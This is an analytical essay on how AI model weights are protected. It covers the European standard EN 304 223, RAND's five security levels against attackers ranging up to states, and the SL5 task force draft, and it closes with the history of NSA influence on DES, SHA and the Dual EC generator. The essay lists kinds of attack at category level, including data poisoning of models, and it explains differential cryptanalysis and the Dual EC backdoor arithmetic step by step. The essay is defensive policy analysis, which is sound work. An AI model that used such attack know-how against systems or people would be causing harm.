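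The provisions on threat modelling leave much to the company's judgement. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks". They should review the analysis regularly and cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The examples do not include theft of the model's weights. An auditor can check that a threat analysis exists, but a company could leave foreign intelligence services out of it and still conform.

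Operators may also choose their controls by cost and by their own "corporate risk tolerance". That tolerance is a poor guide when other people bear much of the harm. A company might reasonably accept a small chance that someone steals a model it plans to replace next year, but the thief could use that model against hospitals for much longer.

The supply-chain provisions are easier to test. The 2023 guidelines described providers that buy well-secured, well-documented components and are ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems. DSIT dropped the expectation of being ready to switch and allowed poorly documented models, provided the operator can justify the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls to reduce it and shares this documentation with users. Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. These changes softened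 the advice but gave auditors records to ask for, and ETSI kept DSIT's wording.

Only one provision in the standard mentions model weights, and it requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights or training data could be confidential. Two related measures did become firmer between the guidelines and the code. Developers must now publish hashes of the model components they release, and must limit attacks through any query interface they offer to customers.

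The stronger measures in the April 2024 deployment sheet, such as two-person control over weights, are missing altogether. Secrecy cannot explain their absence, because the measures were already public in the sheet, which the NCSC helped write nine months before DSIT published the code. The standard's references do not include the sheet.

### One baseline for every attacker

The European standard does not mention states, intelligence services or espionage. It does not rank attackers or set levels of protection. An organisation's duties depend on its role, such as developer or operator, but a start-up with a booking assistant has the same duty of "proportionate" protection as a laboratory with some of the world's most valuable model weights. ETSI accurately describes the requirements as a baseline.

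The hypothetical missile-parts company counts as both a developer and an operator because it retrained its model. Suppose its threat analysis covers criminals and dishonest employees, and it encrypts the weights, restricts access to a short list of staff and documents everything. An auditor could well pass it. The standard would not require the auditor to ask whether one bribed administrator could copy the weights, and it only recommends using independent security testers.

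A public standard could contain levels without revealing any secrets. Britain's rules for telephone and internet companies already do something similar. The UK government took the technical content of its telecoms security code from draft NCSC guidance, which followed a detailed analysis of the sector's security. The *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, the government's current proposal to update the code, sorts providers into tiers and sets dates by which certain providers should carry out each measure. The code supports binding regulations and covers one national industry that officials know well. But with AI, officials were writing for almost every kind of organisation, in a text that many countries would have to accept.

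### Who joins and who votes

ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and governments, from over 60 countries, according to its announcement of the standard (ETSI 2026). Four European groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment pay a reduced fee of €2,100. ETSI's 2025 report to the European Commission states that they have the same rights as other full members to propose work and hold office. At least four members must back a proposal for a new standard, according to ETSI's *Standards making*.

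The AI security group has included a Chinese company, Huawei, since ETSI named its founding members in 2019. The others were BT, Cadzow Communications, the NCSC and Telefónica. In January 2020 the group chose a chairman from BT, with Kate Reed of the NCSC as first vice-chair and Tieyan Li of Huawei as second (ETSI, 2020). Six months later the British government, on NCSC advice, ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. A committee leaflet (ETSI, 2026) still lists Li as a vice-chair but does not give the officers' employers.

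ETSI could hardly have arranged this differently under its own principles, since it declared when the group elected a new chair in 2023 that its technical bodies "cannot be exclusive" (ETSI, 2023). Huawei also has its own AI systems to defend, and there is no sign in the near-identical texts that it weakened anything. But its presence limits what the NCSC can contribute, because a British delegate could hardly cite intercepted Chinese messages in front of a Huawei engineer.

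Companies have less power over a European standard once the committee has approved its draft. The approval then runs as follows:

1. ETSI's secretariat checks the draft and sends it to the national standards bodies.
2. Each body holds a public enquiry in its own country, collects comments and casts a weighted vote. ETSI allowed 90 days for this stage when EN 304 223 went through.
3. Consumer and other public-interest groups may comment, but only national bodies vote, as ETSI's account of the procedure makes clear.
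4. An ETSI technical officer checks how each comment has been classified. The procedure also provides for a second weighted vote, which ETSI's *NSOs Guide* covers.

Huawei can therefore help draft a European standard and vote on a technical specification in committee, but it has no vote in the final national ballot. Chinese influence on standards is a current concern in Brussels. ECIPE (2023), a think tank there, describes the EU's 2022 standards strategy as a "rather defensive" response to the risks of China's policies and growing technological strength.

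Everyone else's access to drafts varies by country. The British body, BSI, puts all its draft standards online for anyone to read, but nine of the 38 national bodies in ETSI's report had no online platform for draft national standards and no plans for one. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the day the first vote closed, so it probably didn't need a second vote. The published standard gives the dates of the enquiry but no vote tally or comments, so readers cannot tell whether any country asked for stronger protection.

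The two relevant ISO and IEC committees, SC 27 for information security and SC 42 for AI, work through national delegations at every stage. China can vote in both, but not in ETSI's national ballot. Delegations in SC 27 rejected two NSA ciphers. Both committees keep in touch with ETSI's committees. In December 2025 a security study group at the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, sent a progress report on its own AI security strategy to working groups in SC 27 and SC 42 and to ETSI's AI committee. A measure that fails in one committee may therefore be considered in another.

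### Threat judgements without the evidence

The NCSC also publishes assessments that openly draw on secret material. It compiled *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, using "classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open source". Readers cannot see which of these sources supports which conclusion.

British intelligence analysts use fixed phrases to express probability. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and a "realistic possibility" about 40% to 50%. This lets an agency state how confident it is without revealing its reasons.

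In the 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to improve existing methods, such as searching for software flaws, studying victims and writing malware. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that the agency thought this "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027. Startups Magazine reported a less confident judgement, that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 unless defences improved significantly.

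Outsiders could in principle score such forecasts once the forecast period ends. An agency whose "highly likely" events happened about 85% of the time would earn some trust, even if it never revealed its sources. But "volume and impact" would be hard to score without an agreed measure of either, and a single "realistic possibility" forecast wouldn't count against the agency whether or not the event happened.

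The assessments can still inform a company's use of the standard. EN 304 223 requires organisations to keep all staff aware of the latest AI-related threats and to update their security training when substantial new ones appear. A firm could use an NCSC assessment for both purposes. Intelligence would then affect how the firm applies a public rule, without anyone having to share it with the standards committee. The firm would learn to expect faster and more frequent attacks, but not whether to shield its server room or vet its administrators more thoroughly.

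These forecasts go out of date quickly. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked two years ahead, but the 2025 assessment replaced it after sixteen months. In 2026 the centre's chief warned, in NCSC's *Cyber chief*, of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment. Organisations already knew about most of the weaknesses it was telling them to fix, which fits the NSA's experience on friendly networks.

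### What the route gained and what it cost

The strongest argument for going through ETSI is reach. The NCSC can advise a Slovak hospital but can't make its advice a national standard in Slovakia, whereas national bodies have to adopt a European standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) records that Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025. Anyone can download the text for free.

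Numbered requirements are also useful in purchasing. A hospital can require a supplier to meet EN 304 223, which is more precise than asking it to follow good practice. Under the standard, an organisation that uses an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, makes conformance testing more consistent, but assessors must still judge what protection is "proportionate".

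The standard has less legal force than its European label suggests. Under EU law, a company that follows certain standards requested by the European Commission is generally presumed to meet the legal duties those standards cover. EN 304 223 went through the procedure for members' own proposals, and the Estonian catalogue does not link it to any directive or regulation. Following it therefore does not by itself establish "adequate" cybersecurity under the AI Act. ETSI's work is closer to binding law under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. According to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026), ETSI opened the approval process for 17 standards under that act in August 2026.

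Legislation may yet give Britain some of what the standard leaves out. In October 2026 the government announced changes to the law and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). An amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government also intends to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). If Parliament agrees, officials could discuss a real attack with fewer governments than are represented in ETSI, and without the involvement of ETSI members such as Huawei.

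The committee was fairly quick, although critics of consensus standards usually complain of delay. The British code came fourteen months after the NCSC guidelines, and the European standard followed a little over ten months later. ETSI has since shortened the enquiry and vote. Even so, the technology moved ahead of the standard, which has no provisions written specifically for AI agents. It does require operators to restrict an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. Within five months of the standard's adoption, six agencies had published separate guidance on agents.

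ETSI members had little to water down, because British officials had already settled on "proportionate protections" before any foreign delegation could object. The other common complaint, that committees settle for the lowest common denominator, therefore does not apply here. The officials may have anticipated what a committee would accept, or they may have wanted a minimum that ordinary companies could meet. Either motive would have produced the same text without the NCSC holding back a secret.

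A buyer worried about a foreign intelligence service can now cite a European standard in a contract, but still has to specify how much protection is enough. To do that, the buyer needs a scale that ranks attackers and lists protective measures for each level.

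## RAND's security levels: a public specification against state attackers

The American research institute RAND published such a scale in 2024, before ETSI's committee finished its first version. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers from hobbyists to the strongest intelligence services and lists the measures a company would need against each. Anyone can download the report, so it is a good test of how far a public document can go against states, though an imperfect one because some of the people who helped with it had access to secrets.

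### How RAND built the scale

The RAND report draws on interviews with 32 experts, according to its method chapter (its conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Six came from the security industry, two specialised in insider threats, and six were government national security staff who worked on information security. The acknowledgements also include Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who once led its cybersecurity directorate. The report also draws on academic papers, company security reports, government documents and press coverage.

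From this material they compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. The authors found public evidence that attackers had used most of these methods against real systems. They included some newer methods, several of them specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely. They also included a few advanced methods without public evidence because more than one expert testified that states had used them.

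That testimony reveals only a small part of the secret knowledge behind it. People who knew about the operations vouched that a method works, but left out who had used it, when, and against whom. Readers have to trust them, but they learn that the method belongs on the list.

The experts then estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic defences, plus any defence the method was meant to overcome. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Criminal groups and insiders get the top score on two of the 38 methods, a state's standard operations on nine, and its top-priority operations on 20.

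These scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The number of methods that only states can use is nine by RAND's printed scores, eight in the accompanying text and "about a dozen" in the summary. On any count, these methods include getting a spy hired, planting a hidden weakness in a product, and reading the stray signals that equipment gives off.

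### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into categories by the staff, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each category.

| Attacker | Staff and time | Budget for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
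| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading states, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Strongest states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

States also have advantages that a criminal group can't easily buy, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company deciding between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge whether a government would use one of its few top-priority operations on the company's model.

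RAND used the experts' scores to assign security measures to levels. Each measure starts at the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method it blocks. For example, criminals score 1 for reading stray signals, while states running a standard operation score 2, which is above the threshold, so protection against this method starts at SL4.

The scores describe one attempt, and an attacker may make several. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 80%. A measure that looks unnecessary against one criminal group may be worth having if many groups are trying, as RAND acknowledges in general terms.

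SL1 and SL2 are good ordinary corporate security, with prompt updates, two-factor login, encrypted storage, staff training and outside testing. SL3 adds serious protection against insiders. Few people can access the model weights, those who can must use software that makes copying them hard, and an intruder has to get past two independent layers of defence.

SL4 requires a company to stop trusting things that most companies take for granted. At the most sensitive points, it must build critical rules into dedicated hardware instead of relying on software or general-purpose hardware. It must also audit the code inside its devices, occasionally test its employees' integrity and vet its investors. Its security staff need experience dealing with intelligence agencies and the authority to refuse colleagues' requests to relax a rule.

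A company at SL5 would look much like a secret government facility. Except in production use, it would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. It would supervise everyone who entered, and either make its own hardware and software or buy from extremely reliable suppliers. The benchmark also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence material.

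The number of independent layers doubles at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of breaching each layer, the chance of breaching them all would fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16 to 1 in 256. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who manages several of them, so the true improvement would be smaller.

The agencies' April 2024 deployment sheet recommends two-person control and isolated storage, which correspond to measures that RAND introduces at SL3 and SL4. Unlike the sheet, RAND states which attackers these measures are meant to stop.

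A buyer still cannot simply write "SL4" into a contract. Nevo and colleagues describe the benchmarks as informative but say they should not be used as a complete standard or compliance regime. The benchmarks include suggested measures but not the repeatable tests an auditor would need.

### What was out of reach in 2024

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think anyone could use products then on the market to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It thought that developing and installing the necessary measures might take about five years, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community.

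Some of the missing protections were technical. *Securing AI Model Weights* calls for a device that would store a model's weights the way a hardware security module stores keys, answering queries without releasing the weights. Many experts also favoured confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. They considered it achievable in the near term, but not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

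Other measures require powers that companies lack. A government can check applicants against intelligence files and investigate their foreign contacts, while an employer mostly has to rely on references and public records. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists government-standard vetting among the measures for the top two levels and again says that companies might need official support to reach those levels. A law has since required the NSA to write a security playbook for AI.

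In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 work, proposes a national, government-backed effort to reach the highest level, and argues that AI systems are becoming part of the economy, defence and critical infrastructure.

### A draft standard for the highest level

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security strategists founded a task force to work out what SL5 would involve in practice. It is part of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a technical standard and a roadmap as the task force's main products. The task force wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

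Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They worked with about 100 technical specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. The people they thank include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they caution that this does not imply endorsement. The task force's staff wrote the draft with experts they had brought together and are now asking for comments, so it is not a consensus standard, despite its title.

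The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls, or individual protective measures. They add to a public NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. The first draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Laboratories would do their research on a network cut off from the outside world. They would keep the most valuable weights in separate enclaves within that network, each inside a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code could run.

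Much of the detail comes from rules that American agencies wrote to protect their own secrets. The draft's secure rooms follow the published construction standards for rooms that hold intelligence material. The references for two NSA documents on shielding and emissions link to copies on private archive sites, one of them a mirror of Cryptome, which is known for posting documents that governments would rather keep private. A determined reader without a clearance can therefore learn a good deal about defensive practice, although not always through official channels.

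The task force is frank about what it does not know. Its open questions include the following:

- whether a private employer can vet staff well enough, or needs government help;
- whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model;
- how much shielding the equipment racks need;
- whether a company that certifies its own secure rooms gets the same assurance as one that a government inspects.

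The question about corrupted data is an unsolved research problem, and an agency may know no more about it than a university does. But governments have measured and tested shielding for decades, so someone with a clearance may well be able to answer the shielding question today. For now, the task force has to choose between the full NSA specification for shielded racks, which may be excessive, and a reduced one that may not be enough.

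Chip manufacturers are another constraint. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's security design for its Blackwell chips excludes physical attacks and relies partly on a separate processor to isolate the chip's memory. New hardware protections take years to develop, and secret briefings would not shorten that by much, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to persuade chip companies well in advance.

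### Where the companies place themselves

The published targets of two leading AI companies are well below SL5. Google DeepMind (2025) first attached recommended security levels to its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in February 2025. In April 2026, it raised the level for misuse risks to what it calls "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online summary of the change, this means RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

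Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to go ahead without reaching the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of comparable models. If every company reasoned this way, none would have to improve first. But Google DeepMind notes that it may apply stricter measures than the framework specifies, so its actual defences may be better than its published target.

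Anthropic uses its own scale. Under its 2025 policy, it judged its "ASL-3" security standard by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". Anthropic narrowed this standard in May 2025, according to its public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state.

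Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. When explaining the rewrite, it cited RAND's conclusion that the highest security level was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

Neither Google DeepMind, with SL2+, nor Anthropic, with ASL-3, promises to stop a state's standard operation, let alone a top-priority one. Both companies could improve their security a great deal by working through RAND's public list. For now, they seem to lack suitable hardware, and perhaps the willingness to slow their own research, more than they lack classified knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that such knowledge would change what most defenders do next.

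### What open evidence can show

RAND could assemble its catalogue because so much about state methods was already public. Files leaked in 2013 showed that American spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. In 2017 outsiders published stolen NSA hacking tools and CIA documents about the CIA's own tools. Victims also publish accounts of attacks. Nevo and colleagues cite one from the security company Kaspersky, whose employees' iPhones an attacker had infected with spyware. Court documents provide names and dates. In 2018, for instance, American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers and described the emails and software they had used to break into political organisations.

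A defender often needs to know only the general class of attack. SL4, for example, includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a thief could copy the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model in a little over nine days, but at ten kilobytes per second it would take more than two and a half years. These times are the same whether the thief bribed an engineer or used a software flaw that nobody else had found, so a defender can design the limit without secret information about the attacker.

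RAND's experts disagreed even about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The task force includes such a limit in its draft but has not chosen a number. The limit also does little to protect research ideas, which can be short enough to pass on in conversation. The 20 experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at conferences and social events. Companies can recognize that risk without an intelligence briefing.

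The public record is much weaker on how often states use a method and how often it works. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacks that do become public are disproportionately the ones that someone noticed, so a catalogue built from them will tend to underrepresent the methods that are hardest to detect.

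The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, and about the measures in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed far more about what states could do, especially with side channels and large stocks of software flaws unknown to the maker. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Shared access to the classified record might settle part of that disagreement, but not all of it, because the experts also disagreed about how much the measures would reduce productivity.

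The scale helps the missile-parts company picture an attacker with 100 people and a year to work. But the company cannot tell from the scale whether such an operation is under way, or which of its defences that attacker already knows how to beat.

### One link between two data centres

For a laboratory to send model weights over a network link between sites in two cities, the task force's draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If an attacker had a 10% chance of beating each device and the two had no weakness in common, the chance of beating both would be 1%.

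Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether this arrangement would withstand an attack by a state. They also leave open whether certified commercial devices are good enough or whether laboratories need "Type 1" equipment, which the NSA approves for classified information. For now they require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

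Suppose the laboratory can make only one improvement this year. It can move the weights on guarded disks, assumed here to carry no risk, or vet and monitor its administrators more closely. Suppose also that the chance of insider theft is 20%, that better vetting would halve it, and that the two risks are independent. The table gives the overall chance of theft under two assumptions about the link. All the figures are invented for illustration.

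| Chance that the attacker can beat the link | No improvement | Guarded disks | Better vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 20% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 20% | 64% |

The laboratory should spend the money on vetting if the link is sound, but the disks matter most if a foreign service has already found a way through both devices, because vetting then achieves little. The better choice changes from vetting to the disks when the chance of beating the link reaches about 11%. To decide, the laboratory only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that figure, not how the attack works.

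Without a warning, the laboratories would have to guess the answer. An agency that knew it could tell them in one sentence, such as "do not rely on these two devices", but the foreign service could then learn that someone had discovered its method, as it could from a public notice about a maintenance port.

The two-device arrangement follows the NSA's public "Rule of Two", which comes from a programme that lets government users protect classified information with layers of commercial products. The NSA presumably would not have allowed this if it had known that foreign services could routinely get through those layers. But the handbook the task force cites dates from February 2021 and may not reflect what the agency has learned since.

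## Encryption standards shaped by the NSA, from DES to Speck

A laboratory that relies on the NSA's "Rule of Two" has to infer what the agency knows from what it allows. In encryption, outsiders can now check some such inferences, because they have rediscovered the NSA's secrets or read leaked files about them. The agency strengthened two public standards, the cipher DES and the hash function SHA, without explaining how. Many cryptographers believe it later planted a back door in a third, the random number generator Dual EC. The agency then proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to an international committee, but the proposal failed because too many delegates refused to trust the agency's assurances.

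### A cipher with unexplained tables

In the early 1970s the US government had no public method for encrypting its unclassified computer data. Military ciphers were secret, and few people in companies or universities knew how to design a cipher, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's forerunner, called for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974, and asked the NSA to help evaluate them. The bureau chose a cipher from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

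DES encrypts 64 bits of text at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and runs 16 rounds. Each round mixes one half with part of the key, looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to alter the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Everything else in the cipher amounts to simple sums of bits, which a mathematician could easily undo, so the strength of DES depends on what is in the tables.

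The bureau published the tables but not the reasons for them. It held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics on 21 and 22 September 1976, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) wrote up. The participants concluded that DES was sound, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). But some objected that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. Critics suspected a "trapdoor" that only the NSA could use.

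### The attack behind the tables

IBM and the NSA were hiding a technique now known as differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then studies how the difference travels through the cipher:

1. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages. The key therefore cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to an S-box, and the attacker knows their difference without knowing the key.
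2. An S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. In one DES table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. Eight of those pairs produce the output difference 0010, whereas an even spread would give two.
3. The attacker links such likely steps into a pattern that runs through most of the rounds.
4. When a pair of encrypted messages shows the final difference that the pattern predicts, the attacker assumes the pattern occurred and works out which key bits fit. Enough pairs reveal the key.

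A designer who knows about the attack can choose tables that make every such pattern rare. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Don Coppersmith (1994) published the criteria he and his IBM colleagues had used twenty years earlier. Under one of them, no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference may share an output difference, so an attacker can predict the output difference of any one S-box at most a quarter of the time. Other criteria force a difference to spread, so the attacker has to predict the output differences of many S-boxes.

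The attacker's best pattern involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and holds through such a round about once in 234 attempts. It has to hold through six of these rounds, so the attack needs roughly 234^6, or about 160 trillion, messages.

Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* later turned this technique into the first known attack on the whole cipher that took less work than trying every key. The attack needs 2⁴⁷ chosen messages (about 140 trillion), while there are 2⁵⁶ keys (about 72 quadrillion), so on paper it takes roughly 500 times less work. Coppersmith points out that this comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is, because a codebreaker can try keys on private computers but has to get the victim's machine to encrypt the chosen messages. At a million messages a second, that would take about four and a half years.

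IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Outsiders published the technique only around 1990, so for about 13 years DES protected its users against an attack they didn't know about. According to Coppersmith, IBM and the NSA kept the design criteria for DES secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

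Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes, so he has a stake in this story, but anyone can test his criteria against the published tables, and the amount of work the outsiders' attack takes supports him. The NSA's contribution is much less clear. The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but "did not tamper with the design" in any way. Walter Tuchman of IBM insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". However, Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reported that the NSA's Dickie George told a conference that year, "We had to change the S-boxes". George, then technical director of the agency's defensive arm, had spent a year going through the agency's old documents and found that its evaluation teams' notes did not all agree.

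The designers' secret knowledge did not extend to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. This attack uses messages that the codebreaker knows but did not have to choose. One of IBM's criteria happened to help against it. Coppersmith described a stronger version of that criterion that would have helped more, but he did not recall it being on IBM's list.

### The shorter key

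However, the NSA weakened DES by pushing for a shorter key. In a declassified history quoted by the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency's historian writes that it helped IBM strengthen DES against everything except "brute force", meaning a search through every key. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. The Senate committee said more gently that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

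Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible keys. Going from 64 bits to 56 therefore reduced the number by a factor of 256, and going to 48 would have reduced it by the same factor again. Officials at the standards bureau estimated that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every 56-bit key. At that rate, trying every 48-bit key would have taken about 66 years.

Purpose-built machines were the greater worry. At another workshop, in August 1976, most participants thought $10 to $12 million would buy a machine that could search all the keys in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. In 1998 a machine costing $220,000 found a key in a few days, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier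 recalls in *The Legacy of DES*.

George says the key was short because nobody expected DES to last as long as it did. A short key is also what one would expect from an agency that wanted to keep out clever attackers while leaving a way in for very rich ones. Either way, the public could judge the key for itself, since critics in 1976 could estimate the cost of a search with arithmetic and a guess about the price of chips. They could make no comparable argument about the S-boxes, the part of DES where the NSA had helped them.

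### A one-bit correction to SHA

Anyone who uses a hash to check that a model file is genuine assumes that nobody can create a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. With a collision, an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then substitute a malicious one.

NIST published the Secure Hash Standard in 1993 and altered it two years later. Cryptographers now call the two versions SHA-0 and SHA-1. NIST said only that the change corrected a technical weakness, though the NSA had reportedly found a way to make collisions.

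In 1998, Chabaud and Joux, two researchers at a French defence centre, independently worked out why the change mattered by comparing the two versions in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Both versions expand each block of the file from 16 words of 32 bits to 80 words by combining earlier words. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker can study one position on its own. That position has only 65,536 possible starting patterns, few enough to try them all. Chabaud and Joux found that 128 of them met their basic conditions for a difference that cancels itself out by the end.

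SHA-1 also rotates each new word by one bit. This moves bits from one position to the next, so an attacker can no longer treat the positions separately.

Chabaud and Joux estimated that finding a collision in SHA-0 would take about 2⁶¹ steps. A brute-force search on any hash of the same length takes about 2⁸⁰, roughly 500,000 times as many. Their method gave no advantage against SHA-1. In August 2004 Joux announced an actual SHA-0 collision, which had taken about 80,000 hours of processor time.

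People who adopted the unexplained correction in 1995 were therefore better protected, and could have learned why three years later. More refined differential attacks eventually broke SHA-1, and *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (2019) reviews them. SHA-1 security certificates were still on sale in 2019, so some companies were slow to act even after the weakness was public.

### Two points on a curve

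Encryption programs need secret random numbers to make keys. A computer collects a small amount of physical randomness, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator expands it into a long sequence of numbers. Someone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

Dual EC is a generator of this type that uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number *s* means adding *s* copies of it together. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* is enormous, but no practical method recovers *s* from the result.

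The standard gives everyone the same two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number, *s₁*. To produce output, it multiplies *Q* by *s₁*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and releases the other 240. To get its next secret, *s₂*, it multiplies *P* by *s₁* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can predict the generator as follows:

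1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 values for the missing 16 bits. One of them leads back to the point *s₁Q*.
2. Multiply this point by *d*. The result is *d*(*s₁Q*) = *s₁*(*dQ*) = *s₁P*.
3. Take the horizontal coordinate of *s₁P*. This is *s₂*, the generator's next secret, and all later output follows from it.

We can see why the trick works by using ordinary numbers. Let *Q* be 7 and *d* be 5, so that *P* is 35. If the secret is 9, the output is 9 × 7, or 63, and the next secret is 9 × 35, or 315. Multiplying the output by *d* also gives 315. Anyone could divide 63 by 7 to find the 9, but nobody can do that division on the curve, so only the person with *d* has a shortcut from the output to the next secret.

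The designer can easily know *d* by picking one point and multiplying it by *d* to get the other. The points look the same whether the designer kept *d*, threw it away or never had it.

### How Dual EC became a standard

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed the history of the Dual EC random number generator from emails, drafts and committee records. In 2003 the ISO and IEC committee SC 27 was far along with a standard on random number generators that did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on the draft approved it. The American delegation objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement that did include Dual EC. ISO published a standard with Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. NIST's version listed two NIST employees as authors, and Bernstein and colleagues found no public document from the time that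 named the NSA as the source.

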